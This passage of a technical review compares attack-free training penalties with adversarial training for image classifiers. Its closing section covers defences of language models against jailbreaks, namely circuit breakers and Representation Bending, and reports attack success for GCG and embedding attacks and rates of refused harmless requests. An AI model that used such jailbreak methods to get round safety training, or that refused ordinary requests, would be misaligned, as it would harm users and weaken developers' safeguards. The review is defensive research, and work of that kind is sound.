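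The statistic responds unevenly to the penalty weight, β_x. Tripling β_x from 0.001 to 0.003 barely lowers the dependence on the input, but then doubling it to 0.006 cuts the dependence by 86%. A developer who tried only the first three values could reasonably conclude that the weight hardly matters.

On MNIST, by contrast, robust accuracy stayed between 5% and 8.33% when Wang and colleagues raised both weights by a factor of 200. They increased β_x from 0.01 to 2 and β_y from 0.5 to 100, keeping β_y at 50 times β_x. This would be consistent with the two HSIC terms already dominating the loss, so that only their ratio mattered.

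### Why a value of β does not transfer

The effect of β depends on the penalty it multiplies. At β = 1, a flat tail in a layer of 1,000 units adds about 3,300 to the loss under the penalty of Nassar and colleagues, but only 1 under that of Gerum and colleagues with the same target exponent. A network that guesses among ten digits has a task loss of 2.3, so only the first penalty would be far larger than the task loss.

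Changing the width of the layer also changes the balance between the penalty and the rest of the loss. Nassar and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of units, but the ratios of the eigenvalues to their targets grow along a flat tail. With 2,000 units, the same flat tail adds about 13,200β to the loss, four times as much as with 1,000. Penalising more layers also adds more terms to the loss.

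Wang and colleagues needed very different weights for different datasets. Their best values for β_x and β_y were 1 and 50 on MNIST but 0.006 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They also used a much deeper network for CIFAR-10, so the images alone don't explain the difference. When they added the same penalty to PGD training on CIFAR-10, they reduced the weights to 0.0005 and 0.005.

### β and the perturbation size

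The penalty weight β determines how much task loss can increase in exchange for a given reduction in the penalty. Unlike ε in adversarial training, which specifies the perturbations that training covers, β does not specify a perturbation norm or size.

TRADES, the method of *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), generates adversarial examples within ε and penalises the difference between the network's predictions for clean and attacked inputs. In a test with ε fixed at 0.031, raising the penalty's weight gave the same set of permitted perturbations more priority, which increased robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy was smaller on MNIST, probably because the digits are easier to classify.

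Gradient penalties are a partial exception. In the first-order approximation that Wu and Li use, the weight on the absolute entries of the Jacobian equals ε, so it at least has the units of a perturbation. No such approximation connects ε to the weight on a covariance spectrum, because the covariance doesn't measure the response to a perturbation. Johnson and Rim similarly caution that γ, the random number that scales the change in the scores in their penalty, is "not a perturbation radius". With any of these penalties, attacking the trained network at different values of ε is the only way to learn which perturbations it withstands.

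### Attacks used to choose β

Nassar and colleagues updated their networks' weights without adversarial examples. But if a developer picks the penalty weight β by comparing accuracy under attack, adversarial examples still help determine the final network. This can matter a lot, as the CIFAR-10 sweep by Wang and colleagues shows. They chose their penalty weights by performance on a validation set, and clean accuracy is unlikely to have led them to 0.006.

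The attacks add little computation. Testing three values of β with 40-step PGD on 10,000 images takes 1.2 million gradient computations, one per image per step. A single epoch of 40-step adversarial training on MNIST's 60,000 images takes twice as many. Repeating the training run for each weight adds much more. A sweep of ten weights takes at least ten times as long as one ordinary run, while the seven-step PGD training that Shafahi and colleagues timed took 6.9 times as long. Developers have to tune adversarial training too, but the threat model usually determines ε.

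Choosing the β with the best score can also make results look better than they are. Suppose β has no effect, but robust accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of three runs will then be about 2.5 points above the average, and the best of ten about 4.6 points. Averaging over several random starts, as Nassar and colleagues did with three, reduces this bias. A developer also needs to choose β on one set of images and report the result on another.

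Selecting β with a weak attack is also a problem, because it favours any value that makes that attack fail. If the PGD steps are proportional to the gradient, as in both studies of the spectral penalties, selection could favour a β that shrinks the gradient, and therefore the steps, over one that moves the decision boundary. The final test should therefore use stronger attacks than those used to select β.

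Choosing the smallest β at which the statistic reaches its target requires only clean images and no attacks, but it may not make the network more robust. The power-law network of Holzhausen and colleagues had roughly the intended spectrum and no gain in robustness. In the sweep by Gerum and colleagues, this rule could favour the weak penalty even though the strong one gave more robustness.

### Schedules and scaling by loss size

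β doesn't have to stay constant during training. A classical approach in optimisation starts with a small weight and raises it in stages, beginning each stage from the previous solution. In the one-parameter example with a squared penalty, weights of 1, 10 and 100 would move w from 2 to 1.18 and then to 1.02. Jakubovitz and Giryes in effect used a two-stage schedule when they trained networks normally and added their Jacobian penalty afterwards.

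Johnson and Rim adjust the weight at every update. With fixed settings, their penalty improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They then set the weight at update k to

$$\beta_k=0.01\times\frac{L_{\text{task}}}{R},$$

which makes the weighted penalty equal to 1% of the task loss, whatever the size of R. Training has to treat β_k as a constant when it computes the gradients. Otherwise the weighted penalty would simply be 0.01 L_task, and R would drop out.

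After this change, their network reached 99.53% clean accuracy, compared with 99.48% for the original. They also drew γ at random for each update, lowered the learning rate during training and chose among 25 random starts, so the recovery may not be due to the scaling.

Scaling by loss size can also remove a penalty's effect. In the one-parameter example with a squared penalty, training under this rule from w = 2 ends at w = 3, as it would with no penalty. The task loss is zero there, so β_k is zero too. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly could lose most of its penalty in the same way.

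Two loss terms of the same size do not necessarily have the same influence on training. For example, adding 10 to a penalty changes its size but not its gradient. Wang and colleagues tried weights that made the task loss and each HSIC term about equal after the first epoch. The resulting networks had good clean accuracy but little robustness, and only larger weights improved robustness substantially.

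### Constraints in place of weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that when a requirement is non-negotiable, developers should state it as a constraint instead of adding a penalty with a fixed weight. They point out that a weight sets a trade-off and only indirectly determines how closely the network meets the requirement. In one of their examples, half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down.

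For a spectral target, the constraint could be that the fitted exponent α̂ equals α_target. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{task}}+\mu\,(\hat\alpha-\alpha_{\text{target}}),$$

and training adjusts the multiplier μ along with the network:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\eta_\mu\,(\hat\alpha-\alpha_{\text{target}}).$$

The multiplier rises while the exponent is too high and falls while it is too low. In the one-parameter example, the constraint is w = 1. Suppose μ starts at 0, η_μ is 0.5, and we minimise fully over w after each change in μ. Then μ goes through 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 toward 2, while w goes through 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 toward 1. The multiplier converges to 2, the minimum weight the absolute penalty needed, without anyone having to know that value in advance.

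Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of 70%. When they tried the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 came that close. The constrained classifier reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalised one closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time.

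Sometimes no fixed weight works. Another of their examples minimises cos x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. Minimising cos x + β sin x, where β is the penalty weight, gives 90 degrees for every β below 1 and 0 degrees for every β above 1. The simple multiplier rule doesn't converge on this problem either, but a damped version finds the right answer.

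Constraints also have drawbacks. The multiplier can oscillate, and damping it adds settings to tune. Noisy estimates from small batches also make the multiplier fluctuate. If the constraint is on a spectrum, a batch that is too small biases the estimated eigenvalues as well, so training could satisfy the constraint while the true spectrum is off target.

Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a penalty may be more suitable for a regulariser or for a proxy with no clear threshold. A covariance spectrum is such a proxy, since nobody needs an exponent of exactly 1 for its own sake. A constraint would remove β, but the developer would still have to choose the exponent, and choosing it for robustness would again require running attacks. Constraints look more useful for experiments, where they could hold different networks to chosen exponents without also varying the strength of a penalty.

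## Comparison with adversarial training

A substitute for adversarial training should give similar robust accuracy at the same ε without a larger drop in clean accuracy. It should also resist strong attacks and attacks its developers didn't anticipate. The most comparable evidence comes from CIFAR-10, because many researchers test on it with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Benchmark results for adversarial training

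The best network on RobustBench's leaderboard for this test, whose newest entries date from 2024, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a very large WideResNet, a type of convolutional network. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the CIFAR-10 training set, 6,000 times the number it originally contained.

| Training | Network | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
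|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best with an 18-layer network | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| Best without added images | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Single-step training, Wong and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | None | 83.34% | 43.21% |
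| Free training, Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |

Larger networks and extra training images account for much of the progress since PGD training, so a fair comparison with a penalty has to use the same network and data. The two fast forms of adversarial training take little more time than ordinary training and still reach more than 41% robust accuracy, so a penalty whose main advantage is speed has to exceed that accuracy.

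Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but the best network is now only about one percentage point below the ordinarily trained one. *MixedNUTS* (2024), also on RobustBench, combines a robust network with a more accurate one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, though it has to run two large networks for each prediction.

On CIFAR-100, which is harder, the best network on RobustBench's leaderboard has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy after training with 50 million synthetic images. Developers have also scaled adversarial training to full ImageNet, where the usual test has a smaller ε of 4/255. The studies of spectral, bottleneck, class-centre and brain-based targets described earlier include no AutoAttack results on full ImageNet for comparison.

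### A Jacobian penalty under AutoAttack

Le, Tariq and Woo (2023) come closest to a like-for-like comparison in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory*. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on clean images with the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues, using one random projection per image. They also trained the same network on 10-step PGD examples and with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. For Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet, they used an 18-layer network.

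| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian penalty | 84.99% | 20.54% |
| | PGD training | 86.54% | 45.77% |
| | TRADES | 84.71% | 52.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Jacobian penalty | 66.58% | 8.10% |
| | PGD training | 59.77% | 23.28% |
| | TRADES | 57.46% | 27.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Jacobian penalty | 47.65% | 0.19% |
| | PGD training | 33.81% | 8.98% |
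| | TRADES | 35.91% | 8.28% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty gave less than half the robust accuracy of PGD training and slightly lower clean accuracy. On the other two datasets, it gave much better clean accuracy, but on Tiny ImageNet it gave almost no robustness. Le and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight per dataset. A larger weight might have traded some of the extra clean accuracy for robustness.

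The penalty's 20.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack is probably real robustness. Accuracy under 20-step PGD, a weaker attack, was only about two points higher, at 22.67%. If the robustness had come from masked gradients, the gap would probably have been larger.

Le and colleagues also compared what happens inside these networks. The penalised network had smaller activations in its last hidden layer than the PGD-trained one, and its loss was less sensitive to changes in the input:

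| Training | Average loss derivative, clean images | After 20 PGD steps | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0105 | 0.0370 | 20.54% |
| PGD training | 0.0158 | 0.0586 | 45.77% |

By either measure the penalised network looks more robust, but it is much less so. This may be because the penalty shrank the gaps between the class scores in proportion to the Jacobian, which doesn't move the decision boundary. Le and colleagues present the activations as a counterexample to an earlier claim that suppressing activations generally produces robustness. The same problem could affect any target chosen because it is common in robust networks.

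### Other penalties on the leaderboard

An 18-layer network from *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019) does better, with 83.11% clean and 38.50% robust accuracy on RobustBench. The method penalises the change in the loss gradient between an image and a nearby point. It doesn't train the network to classify attacked images, but it chooses the nearby point using the FGSM direction, so it is only partly attack-free. Single-step adversarial training gives a similar network almost the same clean accuracy and about five points more robust accuracy.

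Four methods near the bottom of the leaderboard constrain hidden layers, clusters of activations or Jacobians:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% |
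| *ClusTR* (2020) | 91.03% | 0.00% |

RobustBench doesn't record whether these networks were also trained on attacked images. If they were, the results are even less favourable to the constraints, because PGD training alone gives about 44%.

The leaderboard lists the class-centre loss of Pang and colleagues at 43.48% robust accuracy, although an attack reduced it to under 0.5%. The difference probably arises because the listed network's developers combined the loss with adversarial training, as its clean accuracy is only 80.89%, about 12 points lower than that of the version trained without adversarial examples.

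The power-law target has no comparable result, because Nassar et al., Gerum et al., and Holzhausen et al. didn't use AutoAttack. Gerum et al. also used an ε of less than a third of 8/255 for their CIFAR-10 results. The null result of Holzhausen et al. gives little reason to expect a spectral penalty to do well under the standard test.

### Why attack-free defences have looked stronger than they were

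Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training.

Attack-free training makes this mistake easy to miss. During multi-step PGD training, the network faces a fairly strong attack at every update, so a low loss on clean images isn't enough. A network trained with a penalty computed from clean images may not face an attack until training has finished.

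A well-known case is logit squeezing, which penalises large class scores (logits). If z is the vector of scores, the loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\|z\|_2^2 .$$

This is a simple form of training toward a target, with the size of the scores as the statistic and zero as the target. Researchers often combined it with label smoothing, which lowers the right class's target probability below 1. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the right class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the right class's score exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, whereas with ordinary cross-entropy a larger gap always lowers the loss.

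Shafahi et al. (2019) asked in the title of *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* whether the two techniques together could replace adversarial training. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) report in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that early work associated small logits with less overconfidence and more robustness, but several later papers argued that masked gradients may have been responsible for the robustness.

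Small scores could be misleading. Dividing every score by 100 reduces the penalty by a factor of 10,000 without removing any adversarial examples. Label smoothing could also encourage a network to keep the gap close to 4.5 immediately around each training image and let it fall steeply a little further away. FGSM would then find almost no slope at the image, even though an adversarial example existed within the allowed perturbation.

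Adversarial training doesn't prevent masking if another part of the defence causes it. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020), each hidden layer keeps only its largest activations. The version listed on RobustBench had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but extra restarts of two of the attacks reduced this to 7.40%. An adaptive attack on a different, adversarially trained network with the same mechanism reduced accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate the robustness of defences that change how hidden layers behave.

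### Attacks not seen in training

Adversarial training requires the developer to choose an attack with a particular norm and ε. A hidden-layer target can be defined without a norm or ε, which is one of the better reasons to use one.

Adversarial training against one type of attack can leave a model vulnerable to others. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5. Its accuracy was 69.70% against those attacks, 28.41% against ℓ∞ attacks and 44.94% against ReColor, which alters an image's colours. Accuracy fell to 2.08% against StAdv, which shifts parts of an image slightly instead of adding small changes to pixel values.

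At first sight, the experiment by Le and colleagues suggests that an attack-free penalty protects against a wider range of attacks than adversarial training. They trained their adversarial networks against ℓ∞ attacks and tested them with ℓ2 attacks as well. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty gave 60.98% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, compared with 55.93% for PGD training and 61.04% for TRADES. Against SimBA, it did slightly better than both.

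But the penalty was in effect already designed for ℓ2, because it reduces the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The ℓ2 perturbations were also much smaller. Their length was at most 0.5, whereas an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks is therefore a fairer comparison:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε ≈ 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
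|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty, Le and colleagues | 84.99% | 60.98% | 20.54% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training, Dai and colleagues | 91.17% | 69.70% | 28.41% |

The adversarially trained network does better in all three columns, including against the ℓ∞ attack, which it wasn't trained on. It also has fewer layers and was tested with AutoAttack in the ℓ2 test, while the penalised network was tested only with PGD. The training procedures differed in other ways, so the exact gaps aren't very informative. But these results give no evidence that the Jacobian penalty protects more broadly than adversarial training with a suitable norm.

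Le and colleagues also simulated an attacker who sees a stream of images and must decide immediately whether to attack each one. They tested six combinations of dataset and attack setting, using new images from the internet, and the network with the Jacobian penalty was the easiest to fool in all six.

A more direct test of breadth comes from penalties on the response to random noise. Dai and colleagues added random noise to each image and penalised the distance it moved the network's scores:

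$$R=\beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\|z(x+\text{noise})-z(x)\|_2 .$$

They did this during adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks and tested the networks with twelve types of attack. In the last column below, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all twelve.

| Added penalty | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Average of twelve | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
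| Uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 51.63% | 8.36% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 52.06% | 6.28% |

The noise penalty can be computed without an attack, and it greatly improved accuracy against StAdv. But average accuracy rose by only about three points, and even the better of the two networks withstood all twelve attacks on fewer than one image in ten. Uniform noise also lowered accuracy by ten points against the attack used in training. The experiment shows that such a penalty can broaden the robustness gained from adversarial training, but not what the penalty would achieve alone.

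There is even less evidence for hidden-layer targets. The spectral studies didn't use attacks that shift pixels or alter colours. Li and colleagues tried attacks that change only a few pixels, and similarity to the mouse cortex didn't protect against them. Training toward a target doesn't require the developer to choose a particular attack, but nobody has shown that it protects against many kinds of attack.

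### Pretraining before the task is known

A penalty may have a clearer advantage when a developer trains the hidden layers before choosing the task. Yang and colleagues point out that standard adversarial training for classifiers usually needs the output layer, which doesn't exist yet at that stage. Their penalty applies to the weights of the hidden layers, so developers can use it before adding an output layer.

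In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, then replaced its output layer with a new one fitted to the fixed hidden layer. The penalty made the resulting classifier more robust and no less accurate. When they pretrained on ImageNet, the penalty also brought gains on CIFAR-10, with a similar pattern on collections of dog breeds, flowers and indoor scenes. The penalty was mainly intended for pretraining without labels, but it helped little there. Yang and colleagues say that a comparison with adversarial training is still needed.

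An attack doesn't strictly need an output layer or labels either. It could look for the perturbation that moves the hidden activations furthest,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2 ,$$

and training could then reduce that distance. Researchers have already brought adversarial training into pretraining, as in *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* (2020). On RobustBench, an ensemble of three networks from that work has 86.04% clean and 51.56% robust accuracy. Because adversarial training continued during fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of this robustness came from the first stage. But the work shows that pretraining doesn't rule out adversarial training, so the advantage of a penalty is mostly convenience and cost.

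### Penalties added to adversarial training

Many recent penalties are meant to improve adversarial training, not replace it. The method of Le and colleagues has two parts besides the loss on attacked images. The first uses the sliced Wasserstein distance to pull the distribution of scores on attacked images toward the distribution on clean ones. To compute this distance, they project both sets of scores onto random lines, sort each set along each line and compare the sorted values. If the clean projections are 1, 3 and 5 and the attacked ones are 4, 0 and 2, sorting the attacked ones gives 0, 2 and 4, each 1 away from the matching clean value. The comparison ignores which image produced which value, but the loss on attacked images still uses the labels.

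The second part is a Jacobian penalty. Instead of using random projections, it uses the directions in which the attacked scores would have to move to match the clean distribution. Le and colleagues tested the parts in turn, which makes it possible to separate their effects under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 45.77% | 23.28% | 8.98% |
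| With the distribution penalty | 51.97% | 24.35% | 8.72% |
| With the distribution and Jacobian penalties | 52.57% | 28.36% | 8.91% |

The distribution penalty provided nearly all the gain on CIFAR-10, while the Jacobian penalty provided most of the gain on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, neither penalty improved robust accuracy over PGD training, though together they raised clean accuracy from 33.81% to 37.97%. The Jacobian penalty's weight on CIFAR-10 was 0.002, a tenth of the weight used without adversarial training. Raising this weight from 0.002 to 0.05 slightly reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

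Fakorede and colleagues use a statistic of the network's output probabilities. If p_y is the probability of the right class and there are C classes, they compute

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k}(p_k-p_y)^2},$$

and subtract βM from the loss on attacked images that the network still classifies correctly. With ten classes, M is 0.9 if the right class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each, and it is 0 if all ten are equal. Training therefore pushes the right class further above the rest, whereas logit squeezing pulls the scores together.

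With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.92% to 53.57% for PGD training and from 53.07% to 54.21% for TRADES. Clean accuracy fell by 0.12 points with PGD training and rose by 0.67 points with TRADES. Gains were similar or slightly larger in several other tests. For example, robust accuracy with PGD training rose from 24.07% to 26.38% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.91% to 20.01% on Tiny ImageNet. Robust accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain these gains.

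The baselines differ by more than most of the reported gains. Both groups trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, but Le and colleagues got 45.77% accuracy under AutoAttack and Fakorede and colleagues got 51.92%. Le and colleagues used the network from the last epoch instead of stopping early, which may explain part of this difference. The gap of about six points is as large as the benefit they report from the distribution penalty, so a better-tuned baseline might have removed much of that benefit. The full method from Le and colleagues was only half a point better than TRADES.

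Adding the HSIC bottleneck to PGD training also raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about one point. For comparison, the best network on RobustBench scores more than 15 points higher in robust accuracy than the best one trained without added images.

The gains can be much larger against attacks that training didn't cover. Dai and colleagues penalise the furthest distance that an attack can move the scores,

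$$R=\beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2 .$$

The justification for the penalty is a bound on how much the losses under two attacks can differ. It assumes that moving the scores by some distance raises the loss by at most M₁ times that distance. The difference is then at most M₁ times the sum of the furthest distances the two attacks move the scores, plus a small allowance for sampling error. The penalty directly reduces only the distance for the known attack. Suppose the known attack moves the scores by up to 0.5 and a new one by up to 3. Reducing the first distance to 0.1 lowers the sum only from 3.5 to 3.1, unless the network also becomes less sensitive to the new attack.

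In their experiment, it did become less sensitive. They added the penalty to ℓ2 adversarial training and tested the network on attacks it hadn't seen:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.17% | 89.43% |
| ℓ2, used in training | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| StAdv | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| ℓ∞ | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| ReColor | 44.94% | 65.46% |
| All four attacks | 1.24% | 31.27% |

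This is the best evidence that a penalty can broaden protection, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. However, computing the penalty requires an attack to find the furthest movement, and the reported training time roughly doubled. The size of the gain also depended heavily on the penalty's weight, β. In a separate experiment with half that weight, accuracy against StAdv rose only from 0.79% to 17.44%.

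The penalty also helped when a developer later trained the network against a new attack. After ten epochs of training on StAdv alone, accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.70% to 45.45% without the penalty, but only from 69.84% to 62.22% with it. At this stage, the attack-free noise penalties often made the network less robust to the old and new attacks together.

Some apparent gains from combined methods disappear under adaptive attacks. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network after adversarial training by replacing hidden activations close to their average with the average itself. This should remove small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also removes gradients that an attack would follow. RobustBench therefore includes results from an attack that computes gradients using a smooth approximation of this step, a technique introduced by Athalye and colleagues.

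| Original network | Original robust accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, robustness appeared to improve by one to two points under AutoAttack, but the adaptive attack showed that the modified network was slightly less robust than the original.

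## Hidden-state targets in language models

Researchers have also applied the idea to language models, where an attacker usually wants the model to comply with a harmful request rather than produce a wrong label. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, and a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway is called a jailbreak. Each layer of the model produces a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). A training penalty can push these hidden states toward or away from chosen targets, as it can with an image classifier's activations.

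### Circuit breaking

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train a model so that its hidden states on harmful text stop resembling those of a frozen copy of the original model. They call this circuit breaking because the model's output should break down before a harmful answer is complete.

Let h be the frozen copy's hidden state for some token, and h′ the trained model's hidden state for the same token. The penalty on harmful text is the cosine of the angle between them, cut off at zero, and the penalty on ordinary text is the distance between them:

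$$R_{\text{harm}}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|_2\,\|h'\|_2}\right),\qquad R_{\text{retain}}=\|h-h'\|_2 .$$

At step t of T, the total loss is

$$L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)R_{\text{harm}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,R_{\text{retain}},$$

where α is a constant weight (not the power-law exponent). Training therefore starts with nearly all the weight on disrupting harmful text and ends with equal weights on both terms.

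Suppose that a hidden state has two dimensions and the frozen copy's state is (3, 4).

| New state | Cosine with (3, 4) | Penalty on harmful text | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| (30, 40) | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The penalty reaches zero once the new state is perpendicular to the old one, so turning the state further doesn't reduce it. Like the spectral penalties, it ignores size, so stretching the state to (30, 40) doesn't reduce it either. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful states toward random vectors. With Llama 3 8B, some of these versions failed to converge, and one that did converge left the model less robust than the cosine version.

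### A target for each example

The spectral penalties compare a whole batch with one target, whereas circuit breaking gives each token its own target. Circuit breaking doesn't need a covariance matrix or a batch as large as the layer. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 updates with batches of 16, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

The method needs samples of harmful text but not optimised attacks. Zou and colleagues generated harmful requests and answers with a model that lacked safety training. For Llama 3, which already refused many such requests, they also used harmful answers with the requests removed, so that the text would evoke the hidden states associated with a harmful answer rather than a refusal. Adding these answers reduced average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%.

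They argue that the defence should work against unfamiliar jailbreaks because the model must pass through similar hidden states to write a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. But an attack might reach the answer through states unlike any in the training data. In another experiment, they trained on a single category of harm and found that protection against other categories depended largely on how similar those were to the training category.

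The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary image classifiers. Zou and colleagues point out that no class label is harmful in itself, so there are no "harmful states" to disrupt when an attacker wants a wrong label.

### The original results

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The average below covers plain requests and nine kinds of attack. GCG uses gradients to choose extra prompt tokens, and the embedding attack changes the vectors that represent tokens. MT-Bench scores conversational ability out of 10.

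| Model | Average attack success | GCG | Embedding attack | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 76.7% | 88.7% | 92.1% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 31.7% | 7.8% | 46.3% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breaking | 9.8% | 11.2% | 15.7% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38.1% | 44.5% | 80.4% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 3.8% | 2.5% | 9.6% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

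R2D2, which was adversarially trained against GCG, resisted that attack better than the circuit-broken model did but was much less robust on average. Its lower MT-Bench score may partly reflect different chat training. In a version of Mistral that accepts images, circuit breaking reduced compliance under a PGD attack on the image from 91.0% to 14.3%.

Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harm from the hidden states and stop the answer. This defence is simpler than circuit breaking and came fairly close to it over five tests on Llama 3, where attack success was 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breaking. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so the real gap could be larger.

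### Representation Bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replace the cosine with a distance. Their loss has four terms:

$$L=\tfrac12\|h'-h\|_{\text{safe}}-\alpha\|h'-h\|_{\text{unsafe}}-\beta\,C_{\text{unsafe}}+\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}} .$$

The first two terms keep hidden states on safe text in place and push those on unsafe text away. C is the average cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states on unsafe text, so increasing it encourages a uniform response such as a refusal. The last term keeps the model's output probabilities on safe text close to their original values.

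Unlike the cosine penalty, the distance term has no natural stopping point. In the example above, moving from (3, 4) to (30, 40) counts as a large improvement, and moving further would always count as a larger one. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be sensitive to the weights of the loss terms.

They compared it with the released circuit-breaking models and with versions they trained themselves. The attack success column averages results across eight benchmarks, and the next column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model answered.

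| Model | Training | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | 60.6% | 100% | 59.2 |
| | Circuit breaking, retrained | 19.2% | 97.6% | 59.0 |
| | Circuit breaking, released | 11.7% | 82.0% | 58.9 |
| | Representation Bending | 3.2% | 93.6% | 57.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 34.0% | 92.0% | 67.1 |
| | Circuit breaking, retrained | 8.6% | 89.2% | 66.6 |
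| | Circuit breaking, released | 8.0% | 52.4% | 66.5 |
| | Representation Bending | 3.1% | 89.2% | 65.9 |

The method also reduced harmful answers from other models. On plain HarmBench requests, the rate fell from 17.2% to 7.5% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 11.6% to 6.6% for Gemma2 2B. Gemma2 2B also answered fewer of the harmless requests, down from 98.8% to 82.8%.

Representation Bending's training data include ready-made jailbreak prompts, so the method relies on earlier work by attackers. It doesn't optimise attacks during training, so these prompts don't adapt to the model as it changes.

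### Contrastive representation learning

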